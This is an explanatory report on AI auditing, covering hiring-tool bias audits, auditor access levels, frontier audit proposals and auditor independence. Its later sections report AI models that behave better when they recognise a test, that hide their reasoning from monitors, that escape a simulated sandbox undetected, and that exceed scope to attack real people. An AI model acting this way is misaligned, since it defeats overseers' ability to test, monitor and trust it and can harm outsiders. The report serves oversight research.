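The audit team received internal documents, source code and eight notebooks, the working files in which pymetrics's data scientists build models. One notebook was a blank template. Six came from recent client work, and pymetrics had picked five of those six at random. The last came with the full data behind one client's model. The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned. Afterwards, the auditors watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the files matched normal practice.

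To answer the third question, the auditors manipulated the data that a client supplies about its employees. A client might, for example, submit games played only by people from one demographic group. Every path through the code still led to the bias check. In some attempts the software couldn't produce an acceptable model, and in others it produced a fair one from the manipulated data.

The answer to the fourth question was less reassuring, because the software let data scientists upload a model without checking it. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered a reasonable safeguard.

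The fifth question was about missing data. Players sometimes skip games, and pymetrics fills each gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that some racial groups had more gaps than others and that groups often played differently, so the median might be a poor substitute for some groups' missing values. They repeated the bias check with other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still passed comfortably. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, within the limits they had set out.

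Under their contract, pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 as a grant, in three instalments. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues describe all the payments as "up-front" in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, although the contract allowed the last one to be paid up to thirty days after the project ended. The final report was due thirty days after that deadline, and the team says it had received all the money before it delivered its findings.

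The contract gave pymetrics thirty days to read a draft, remove proprietary information and start fixing any faults. The company could not otherwise edit the results or stop their publication. Wilson posted the contract, the budget, a non-compete agreement and the final report online in *Algorithm Audits*. The auditors removed one section of the report, on how pymetrics trains its models, at the company's request.

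The team also published a peer-reviewed paper. Four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, which is unusual for an audit, though the paper states that they did not alter the methods or results. Readers can partly check this against the final report, which the auditors wrote alone.

Pymetrics strongly influenced the audit's scope. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule as a measure of fairness or to test combined groups, such as Black women. They also did not audit the company's later checks on real applicants or investigate whether the games identify good workers.

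The company's publicity went somewhat further than the audit. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reports that pymetrics' chief executive, Frida Polli, described the audit as a way to ensure that the tests had no disparate impact by race or sex. In a press release, pymetrics promoted "audited AI" as a way to make hiring fairer, more efficient and more effective, but the auditors had not examined efficiency or effectiveness. There seems to have been no public dispute like HireVue's, perhaps because the auditors' list of exclusions was public.

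### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics's recommendations on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, a period that includes the summer of the audit. Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that did not let it edit or veto the research.

Across all employers, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from white applicants and 52.5 per cent of those from Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold, and the company's own researchers had earlier reached a similar result. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. These figures are corrected for the false alarms that hundreds of separate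 tests would produce. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6 per cent.

The affected positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended those applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

This does not show that the Northeastern team made a mistake, because the team checked models against a reference group before release, while the later study looked at actual applicants. Applicants for a particular engineering job may differ from the reference group in education, country or experience, so a model that passed the first test can fail with them. Wilson and colleagues foresaw this problem and saw a reasonable remedy in pymetrics's promise to re-test models on real applicants and withdraw those that failed, but they had not audited the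 re-testing. The new figures suggest that the re-testing either missed many faults or came too late for many applicants.

The study has limitations. About 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race, and many lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force. Bommasani and colleagues think they underestimated the number of affected positions, because they had to exclude positions where too few applicants stated their race. They cannot tell whether other vendors' tools would show the same pattern. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked for comment.

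Bommasani and colleagues also worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. That seems likely, because a vendor that allows this kind of research takes a risk that its competitors can avoid by refusing. Customers cannot tell whether a competitor's tool is better or just hasn't been examined.

### What an impact ratio leaves out

Even a ratio calculated for each job does not measure whether a tool predicts job performance. A tool that selected applicants by tossing a coin would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large enough sample. Wilson told HR Brew (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022) that he did not feel entirely qualified to judge whether the games picked good workers, because he had no training in cognitive science.

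HireVue commissioned an audit from Richard Landers, who spent 18 hours in meetings with its scientists and reviewed nearly 1,000 pages of documents. He concluded that HireVue generally met or exceeded industry standards for developing high-stakes assessments. This is useful evidence about its methods, but an employer would also want to know how well the people it hired through a particular assessment did the job.

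Disabled applicants are usually missing from the calculation. ORCAA noted that employers often don't collect data on disability, so HireVue could not routinely calculate a ratio for it. A single ratio for all disabled applicants would also not be very informative, because a tool could work well for wheelchair users and badly for deaf people.

A case from 2025 shows the kind of problem that a ratio would miss. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) alleges that HireVue and the software company Intuit discriminated against a Deaf Pawnee woman who worked for Intuit and was seeking promotion. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports her claims that the video interview lacked subtitles for some questions and instructions, and that the software could not accurately transcribe her speech. These are allegations, but a tester could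 check for both faults with a handful of deaf volunteers and no statistics. Concerns about accents and speech disorders had already come up in ORCAA's 2020 interviews, which is a point in favour of its method.

A ratio also excludes people who never finish an application. Suppose 100 men and 100 women start an automated interview. All the men finish, and the tool selects 50 of them. Only 60 of the women finish, and the tool selects 30 of them. The selection rate is 50 per cent for both men and women who finished, so the ratio is 1. If the rates instead include everyone who started, the women's rate falls to 30 per cent while the men's stays at 50 per cent, and the ratio is 0.6.

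After ORCAA raised the question, HireVue studied its own records and found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely than others to abandon an assessment. The records did not include people who withdrew before starting. Zuloaga said in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) that minority candidates might need more explicit encouragement to continue.

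Finally, group averages can hide a vendor's repeated rejection of the same person. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a single session can affect every application in that period. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4 per cent of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them. If the ten decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of about 42 per cent, the share would be roughly one in 6,000. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, which the researchers could not measure. But a vendor could reject the same people everywhere and still have a perfect impact ratio if those people were spread evenly across groups.

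### Hiring audits in 2025 and 2026

Vendors now publish audits more often, partly because of New York City's bias audit law. BABL AI audited pymetrics again in 2025. In a summary for applicants, Harver wrote that the results "indicate that our assessments are fair" and that candidates from various backgrounds had nearly equal chances. Bommasani and colleagues used data that end in 2022, so their findings cannot show that the newer audit was wrong. But selection rates alone cannot establish that an assessment is fair to a deaf applicant, or to someone it rejects for reasons unrelated to the job.

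Some recent audits cover more than the city requires. According to Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026), BABL AI examined the company's automated interviewer for differences by age as well as by sex and race, and also reviewed its governance and risk assessment. Eightfold reports a pass in every section. The governance and risk sections check the vendor's procedures rather than the interviewer's decisions.

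The choice of jobs in an audit can matter as much as the choice of questions. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports no evidence of disparate impact in a tool that grades applicants. The analysis used six months of applications for jobs around New York City, but only for the five job profiles with the most applications. This choice is defensible because larger samples give more reliable ratios and a fault in a popular job affects more people. But the audit would not have revealed problems with the tool in jobs outside those five.

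PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) is an audit of a tool that the accounting firm uses as an employer. PwC reserves the right to argue that the city's law does not cover the tool, but it commissioned the audit and published the results. HireVue wrote in its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) that it routinely has third parties audit its tools.

These passes do not show that most hiring tools are fair, because companies that expect a bad result have a reason not to commission an audit. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because companies' lawyers feared an audit would find a problem the company could not fix, after which it could no longer plead ignorance. Engler recalls that Amazon discovered bias against women in its own résumé tool and eventually shut it down, but the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it a few years later.

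### The Coalition for Health AI

An AI tool that worked well on one group of patients may work badly on another, so hospitals that buy AI face much the same problem as employers that use pymetrics. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, at first hoped to address this with a national network of "assurance laboratories", which its leaders proposed in 2023. The laboratories would test health AI models on patient data and report how well the models performed for different groups.

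Critics, including some Republican members of Congress, objected that the Coalition's large members stood to gain. These members included technology companies and leading hospital systems, some of which develop AI themselves. For example, a hospital system that sells a model for detecting sepsis might also run the laboratory that tests a start-up's rival model. It could then charge the start-up a fee, learn the rival model's weaknesses and influence the standard that the model had to meet.

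The Coalition replied that its members also included start-ups and smaller health organisations, and it drafted rules that would make laboratories disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Under those rules, a buyer would know about the sepsis laboratory's conflict of interest, but the laboratory would keep its advantage. However, large hospital systems hold the patient records that such tests need, so a network that excluded all of them might be independent but have very little data for testing.

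The Coalition has also worked with the Joint Commission, which sets standards for American hospitals and accredits them. The Joint Commission (2025) announced the partnership in June 2025, with plans for guidance, practical tools and a certification programme. The two organisations hoped to influence more than 80 per cent of the country's healthcare organisations. Their first guidance followed in September. According to AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025), it covers AI policies, monitoring and "local validation", in which a hospital checks that a tool works in its own setting.

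The voluntary certification opened in June 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The trade magazine 24x7 (2025) had reported that more than 22,000 organisations could apply. Some hospitals evidently wanted it, as Aaron Miri of Baptist Health calls it "long-awaited" in MedWrench's *Joint Commission releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification*.

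The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman explains that the programme assesses a hospital's governance and does not certify individual AI products or uses. It is therefore much closer to ISO 42001 than to the laboratory plan. This also weakens the original objection, because a large member cannot use the certification to fail a competitor's product. Large hospitals still have an advantage, since they can more easily spare staff to write policies and sit on committees. The Coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, says hospitals should be able to use the guidance whatever their resources.

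Local validation could still be valuable. A certified hospital that tests a sepsis model on its own patients may find that the model misses more cases among older people, which a distant laboratory testing it on younger patients might overlook. But other hospitals cannot learn from the certificate what the test found. A hospital choosing between two sepsis models would have to test both, find another hospital willing to share its results, or trust the vendors.

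## How much are auditors allowed to see?

The access a company grants partly determines what auditors can find. The Northeastern University team read pymetrics's source code, so it could check many of the company's claims for itself. ORCAA did not examine HireVue's code and often had to rely on what the company told it.

### Four grades of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by how much of a system the auditor can examine. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and study the outputs. This is enough to measure the résumé tool's impact ratio of 0.75 but not to explain it.

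Grey-box access also lets auditors see some of what happens between input and output, such as the probability the model gave to each possible answer. For recent models, the chain of thought is often the most useful addition. If the résumé tool's chain of thought repeatedly counts employment gaps against applicants, the auditor has a plausible cause for women's lower scores, since women more often take long breaks to look after children. The auditor can test this by submitting the same résumés with the gaps filled.

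White-box access lets an auditor examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it calculates while processing a particular input). The activations might show, for example, that the model infers an applicant's sex from a résumé that doesn't state it. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, fine-tuning can show whether it lacks the information or was only trained to withhold it.

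Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including its training data, documentation and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues would add interviews with staff and access to systems that the company uses only internally. An auditor of the résumé tool might learn that the vendor trained it on the past decisions of a firm that rarely hired women, or that an engineer had reported the low ratio months earlier. This kind of access does not depend on the others, so an auditor could read every document without having access to the weights.

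### Is it enough to query the model?

Casper and colleagues argue that giving a model inputs and reading its outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model can receive so many different inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny share of them, and some faults are very unlikely to appear by chance. If a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, an auditor who doesn't know the phrase will probably never type it.

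An auditor who can only query a chatbot also cannot tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model or gets past the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, on open models first. This is good evidence that white-box methods are powerful, but it also suggests that auditors can get part of the benefit without the developer's weights.

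Access to a model's internals can also help auditors show that a fault is absent. If an auditor tests whether a model panders to its users' politics and gets a thousand even-handed answers, there is still some doubt about the next one. But if a classifier cannot tell from the model's activations whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably has little to base any pandering on. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and a classifier can also fail because the auditor built it badly.

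Google took a different view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. It argues that queries give concrete evidence about the system under audit, work whatever its internal design, and are easy to repeat. It also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is now harder to defend, because models often infer that they may be being tested and may behave differently as a result.

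Later practice supports Casper and colleagues' case for access to records more clearly than their case for access to weights. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, and white-box access was very rare. The most revealing outside work of 2026 relied on records. METR needed a confidential document to find the discrepancy in Anthropic's August risk report, and the Hugging Face investigators needed the agents' transcripts.

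Another case suggests that giving an auditor access to records can help even before the auditor reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company identified the missing set in August while assembling material to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

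Evidence from inside the models still comes mostly from the developers. Anthropic wrote that its analyses of Claude Mythos 5's internals indicated the model was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. Queries alone could hardly have established this, so an outsider would need white-box access to check it.

A developer can also give an evaluator a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which helps to show what the model could do if someone got past them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5 this way in 2026, with internet access, which was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet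 access by default in such tests. Developers therefore have a fair reason to ask, before handing over a model, how the evaluator will contain it.

### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Even a careful study of public products would not qualify. Casper co-wrote the paper with staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which might all gain work if developers adopted its definition. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute whose funding raises separate questions about independence.

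The paper's main reason for auditing whole organisations is that an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company. It describes four ways this can happen:

- The company has many models, and the auditor examines the best-behaved one.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the instructions that accompany a model, so the audited version no longer matches the one in use.
- Each part is safe in isolation, but together they are not. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm when it can carry out a long series of actions.
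- The public product is secure, but the servers that hold the weights are not.

The Hugging Face break-in, six months after the paper appeared, was a good example of the first problem, because an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the unreleased prototype behind it.

Whole companies are much harder to audit than single products, and audits vary in depth. The four AI Assurance Levels are meant to indicate how much readers can rely on a particular audit.

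| Level | Typical duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, its chain of thought, some internal documents and key staff | Limited: the auditor can find glaring faults but relies heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, internal safety documents, samples of logs and training data, staff from several departments | Moderate: the auditor can find negligence and selective reporting in the areas examined |
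| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | High: the auditor can find most concealment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very high: the auditor can detect deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than about a year behind the best. They chose this level largely for practical reasons. Evaluators had already carried out a few AAL-1 audits, and the paper very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. Such an audit adds something to a company's self-assessment, but its conclusions go out of date quickly and reveal little about the company beyond the system examined.

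For the most advanced developers, the paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal. People understand the newest capabilities least, so an auditor's mistake about them could do more harm. At AAL-2, the auditor bases conclusions mainly on direct evidence, for instance by re-running some of the company's own tests and confirming that the audited model is the one customers use. This might cost $1 million or more. In January 2026, the paper predicted that such audits would become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible.

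This is a reasonable compromise, but an important weakness of AAL-2 is that the auditor still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone and the samples are typical of the rest. A pass would therefore give little reassurance to someone who doubts the developer's honesty. The authors also set the boundaries between levels by judgement, and it would take many audits of the same companies at different levels to learn how much more AAL-2 catches.

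Assessments don't always fit one level either. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in duration and access but covered far less of the company. The levels also describe the auditor's confidence, which may be higher than a reader's when the company redacts important evidence, as Anthropic did.

### Why companies limit access, and what might change their minds

A frontier model's weights are valuable to competitors, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Training data and users' conversations may contain personal information that privacy law forbids the company to share. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material, and that an auditor who works for several developers might carry one company's ideas to another.

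Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater danger than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. The comparison is fair, but a company that admits auditors adds their risk to that of its employees. Casper and colleagues concede that companies may be less able to enforce security rules on auditors than on their own staff.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers. The auditor sends an analysis to run there and receives only the results, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. The auditor might first develop the analysis on a mock model. The results can still leak secrets, since some combinations of weights and activations would let a recipient reconstruct parts of the model. The paper therefore suggests that developers be able to object to particular requests, with someone to settle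 the dispute. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AISI have tested software from OpenMined that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's premises, on computers that the company controls. Nuclear inspection is a precedent for this. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person. Companies considering a merger similarly let a separate "clean team" read confidential files, and keep its members out of decisions in which they could misuse the information. Brundage and colleagues also want secure rooms to stop the developer from watching the tests, because it could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

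Staged disclosure gives different people different amounts of detail. A few members of the audit team might see the most sensitive evidence, the company's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. For the résumé tool, the vendor could keep applicants' records on its own machines, let the auditor run the calculations there, and release only the totals. Even totals can identify someone if, for example, only one deaf person applied for a job, so the vendor might have to combine the smallest groups or withhold their totals.

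These methods answer many of the objections to giving auditors access, but a company may also refuse because it fears what they would find. Financial auditors can draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds material without adequate justification, and Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors do the same. This would discourage refusal, but only if the contract lets the auditor publish that conclusion.

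### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it may be under test. If it behaves well because it has recognised the test, the auditor will overestimate how well it behaves the rest of the time. In the same way, an officer who measures speeds only from marked police cars will think that everyone drives carefully, because drivers slow down when they notice the car.

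In December 2026, the UK AISI published results from its pre-release tests of AI models. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one of these tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

The 96 per cent figure does not show how often Mythos 5.2 behaved differently, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and dismiss it. It might also be just as suspicious during ordinary work, in which case its suspicion would not help it tell tests from ordinary work. To know how far to trust a test, an auditor needs to know how much the model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested.

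A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut and counted how often it cheated. It cheated 34 per cent of the time normally, but 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. An auditor who saw only the 7 per cent figure would underestimate Fable 5.2's ordinary rate by a factor of nearly five. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and its author calls the result very tentative.

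With grey-box access, an auditor can read the chain of thought and set aside any run in which the model mentions a test, but models don't always write down that they have recognised one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72 per cent and disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent of interactions.

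The chain of thought is also becoming less informative. AISI found that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

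AISI also asked models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). An auditor who relies on a company's logs of detected misbehaviour should therefore expect them to be incomplete. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

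White-box access helps more, but it still leaves open how much awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's activations, on transcripts from its own automated audit of Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43 per cent of these transcripts the tools connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An auditor with the weights could try to suppress the relevant activations and run the test again, but might not find all of them, and suppressing them might change the model in other ways.

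Evaluation awareness can also lead a model to behave worse. In the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned invalidly that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to have believed that nothing was real. Auditors should therefore treat evaluation awareness as a stronger reason to doubt a good result than to excuse a bad one.

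Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI built a tool that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company. The tool substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be under test. But Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to become better at hiding their awareness, so when models show less suspicion, they might sometimes be hiding it.

Auditors could avoid much of the difficulty by studying what a model does in ordinary use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary but that control should depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and incident response. An outside auditor would need the company's logs for this, which contain the personal data that companies have the best reason to protect. This approach also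 comes too late to prevent the first harm.

### Auditing without permission

Researchers who test AI products without asking the developer have only black-box access, and the developer can revoke it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. It summarises a study of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

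Suspending some researchers' accounts can discourage others. In a talk on the study *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre says that researchers fear losing their accounts and their chances of a job at the companies they criticise. Those who want explicit permission have to join a company's own access programme, so the company decides which researchers get it. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a researcher who wants to test whether someone could trick ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini into helping with a threat to national security, but the companies' terms forbid the test.

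Researchers also face some legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. But "security research" may not include testing for racial bias, and the policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

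In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 for work on the trustworthiness of AI, and NTIA supported one. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it because, she said, the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from section 1201. An exemption would not, for example, have reopened any suspended accounts. The request failed, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, which it read as confirmation that common research techniques don't violate the section.

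A safe harbour for researchers, meaning a promise not to punish them for good-faith research, would address this more directly. It differs from the safe harbour in the Glasgow poll, which would protect companies that had passed a review. Longpre and his co-authors propose that developers make the promise voluntarily, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal version. To be useful, the promise would have to cover both lawsuits and account suspensions, because researchers can't test anything without an account, even if they are protected from lawsuits.

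Deciding who acts in good faith is difficult because a criminal looking for a way past a model's safeguards may type exactly what a researcher would. Brundage and colleagues would protect only researchers who follow established good practice, which might include reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. But a company that defines good practice for itself could protect researchers who find security holes and exclude those who find embarrassing biases.

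The most concrete step so far came from a private company, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws. In January 2026 it launched a standard set of authorisations and legal protections for good-faith AI research. CyberScoop reports that these are meant for research on unintended behaviour and outputs as well as conventional security. They protect researchers only when the company whose system is being tested has adopted them.

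The government has moved more slowly. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported in 2024 that the Justice Department was rewriting its guidance on how organisations should receive reports of flaws. The new guidance would encourage companies to welcome AI researchers but not require them to. The Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201 every three years. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the new requests in the current round into ten classes, with first comments due on 7 December 2026 and replies by 22 March 2027. Petitions closed in August, so if none of the ten classes covers AI research, its supporters will probably have to wait for the next round.

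## How independent are the auditors?

An auditor who has enough access to find a fault may still have reasons to play it down. The company may be an important client, it may buy other services from the auditor's firm, or the auditor may hope to work there next. An auditor can have one of these ties without the others, so it is more useful to ask about each tie than about independence in general.

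The Ada Lovelace Institute also calls outsiders under contract "second-party" auditors. By that definition, hardly any of the audits in the previous sections were third-party audits, though the institute accepts that the two categories may be hard to distinguish in practice.

### Six tests

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one. If the company also pays the auditor, the auditor could lose next year's fee by displeasing it. A company that sets the scope can steer the auditor away from known faults, and a company that controls publication can withhold the faults the auditor finds. An auditor that sells the company other services could lose that income too. The auditor's staff may also own shares in the company, have friends there or want a job there.

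| Test | Paid consultancy (ORCAA for HireVue) | Accredited certifier (Schellman for AWS) | Donor-funded evaluator (METR at Anthropic) | Industry body (Partnership on AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | The client | The client | The developer | Nobody hires it to audit |
| Who pays? | The client | The client | Donors, though the developer supplies free use of its models | Companies and foundations |
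| Who sets the scope? | Client and auditor negotiate | The standard sets the questions, and the client picks the services | Developer and evaluator negotiate | Its board approves the strategy |
| Who controls publication? | The client, unless the contract says otherwise | The client announces the certificate | The evaluator, though the developer can redact | The body itself |
| What else does it sell? | Possibly advice | Audits against other standards | Nothing to developers | Memberships, in effect |
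| Where do staff come from? | Depends on the firm | Depends on the firm, though an accreditor checks its impartiality | Some come from developers | Developers' employees sit on its board |

None of the four passes every test. Accreditation gives an outsider some say over the certifier's conduct, but the client still picks and pays the certifier. METR does well on the payment test but badly on the choice test, because a developer that disliked its last review could decline the next one. The Partnership on AI's independence matters because it writes guidance for auditors, but it lists directors from Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

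A fixed fee only partly solves the payment problem. Suppose the vendor of the résumé tool pays an auditor $100,000 a year whatever the report says, but an honest, critical report would cut the auditor's chance of getting next year's contract from 90 to 50 per cent. That report would reduce the auditor's expected income next year by $40,000 (0.4 × $100,000), and by more if other vendors hear that the auditor is strict.

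### What evaluators accept from developers

METR's rule on accepting cash is stricter than that of any other evaluator that publishes one. METR is funded by donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AISI. It also promises that its reports will disclose any conflict of interest it could not remove.

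METR has tightened its rule on donations from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

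The large exception is free use of the developers' models. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and Barnes listed this free usage among the organisation's conflicting incentives. It can't cover salaries, but a developer that withdrew it could slow METR's other work or force METR to raise more money. METR could end the dependence by paying for usage, but its donors would then be funding the companies it evaluates.

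Apollo Research charges developers for its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and says it generally asks for the market rate. It refuses both fees that depend on the result and separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in that company's evaluation.

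FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also tests models, charges market rates where practical because it doesn't want to subsidise private companies. In *We are committed to transparency*, it caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10 per cent of its annual total, so it could lose all of them as clients and keep at least nine-tenths of its income. This probably protects FAR.AI's independence better than a ban on outcome-based fees would, because the cap also covers future contracts.

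FAR.AI is less independent in what it can publish. It has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, and it refuses any agreement that would limit what it can say about models already released to the public. But it also signs non-disclosure agreements and often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models. METR took no money from Anthropic and still had to accept redactions, so refusing payment does not guarantee control over publication.

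### AVERI's donors

AVERI is a think tank that Miles Brundage co-founded to promote audits of frontier developers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI was not interested in conducting audits itself, but he mentions plans for some pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

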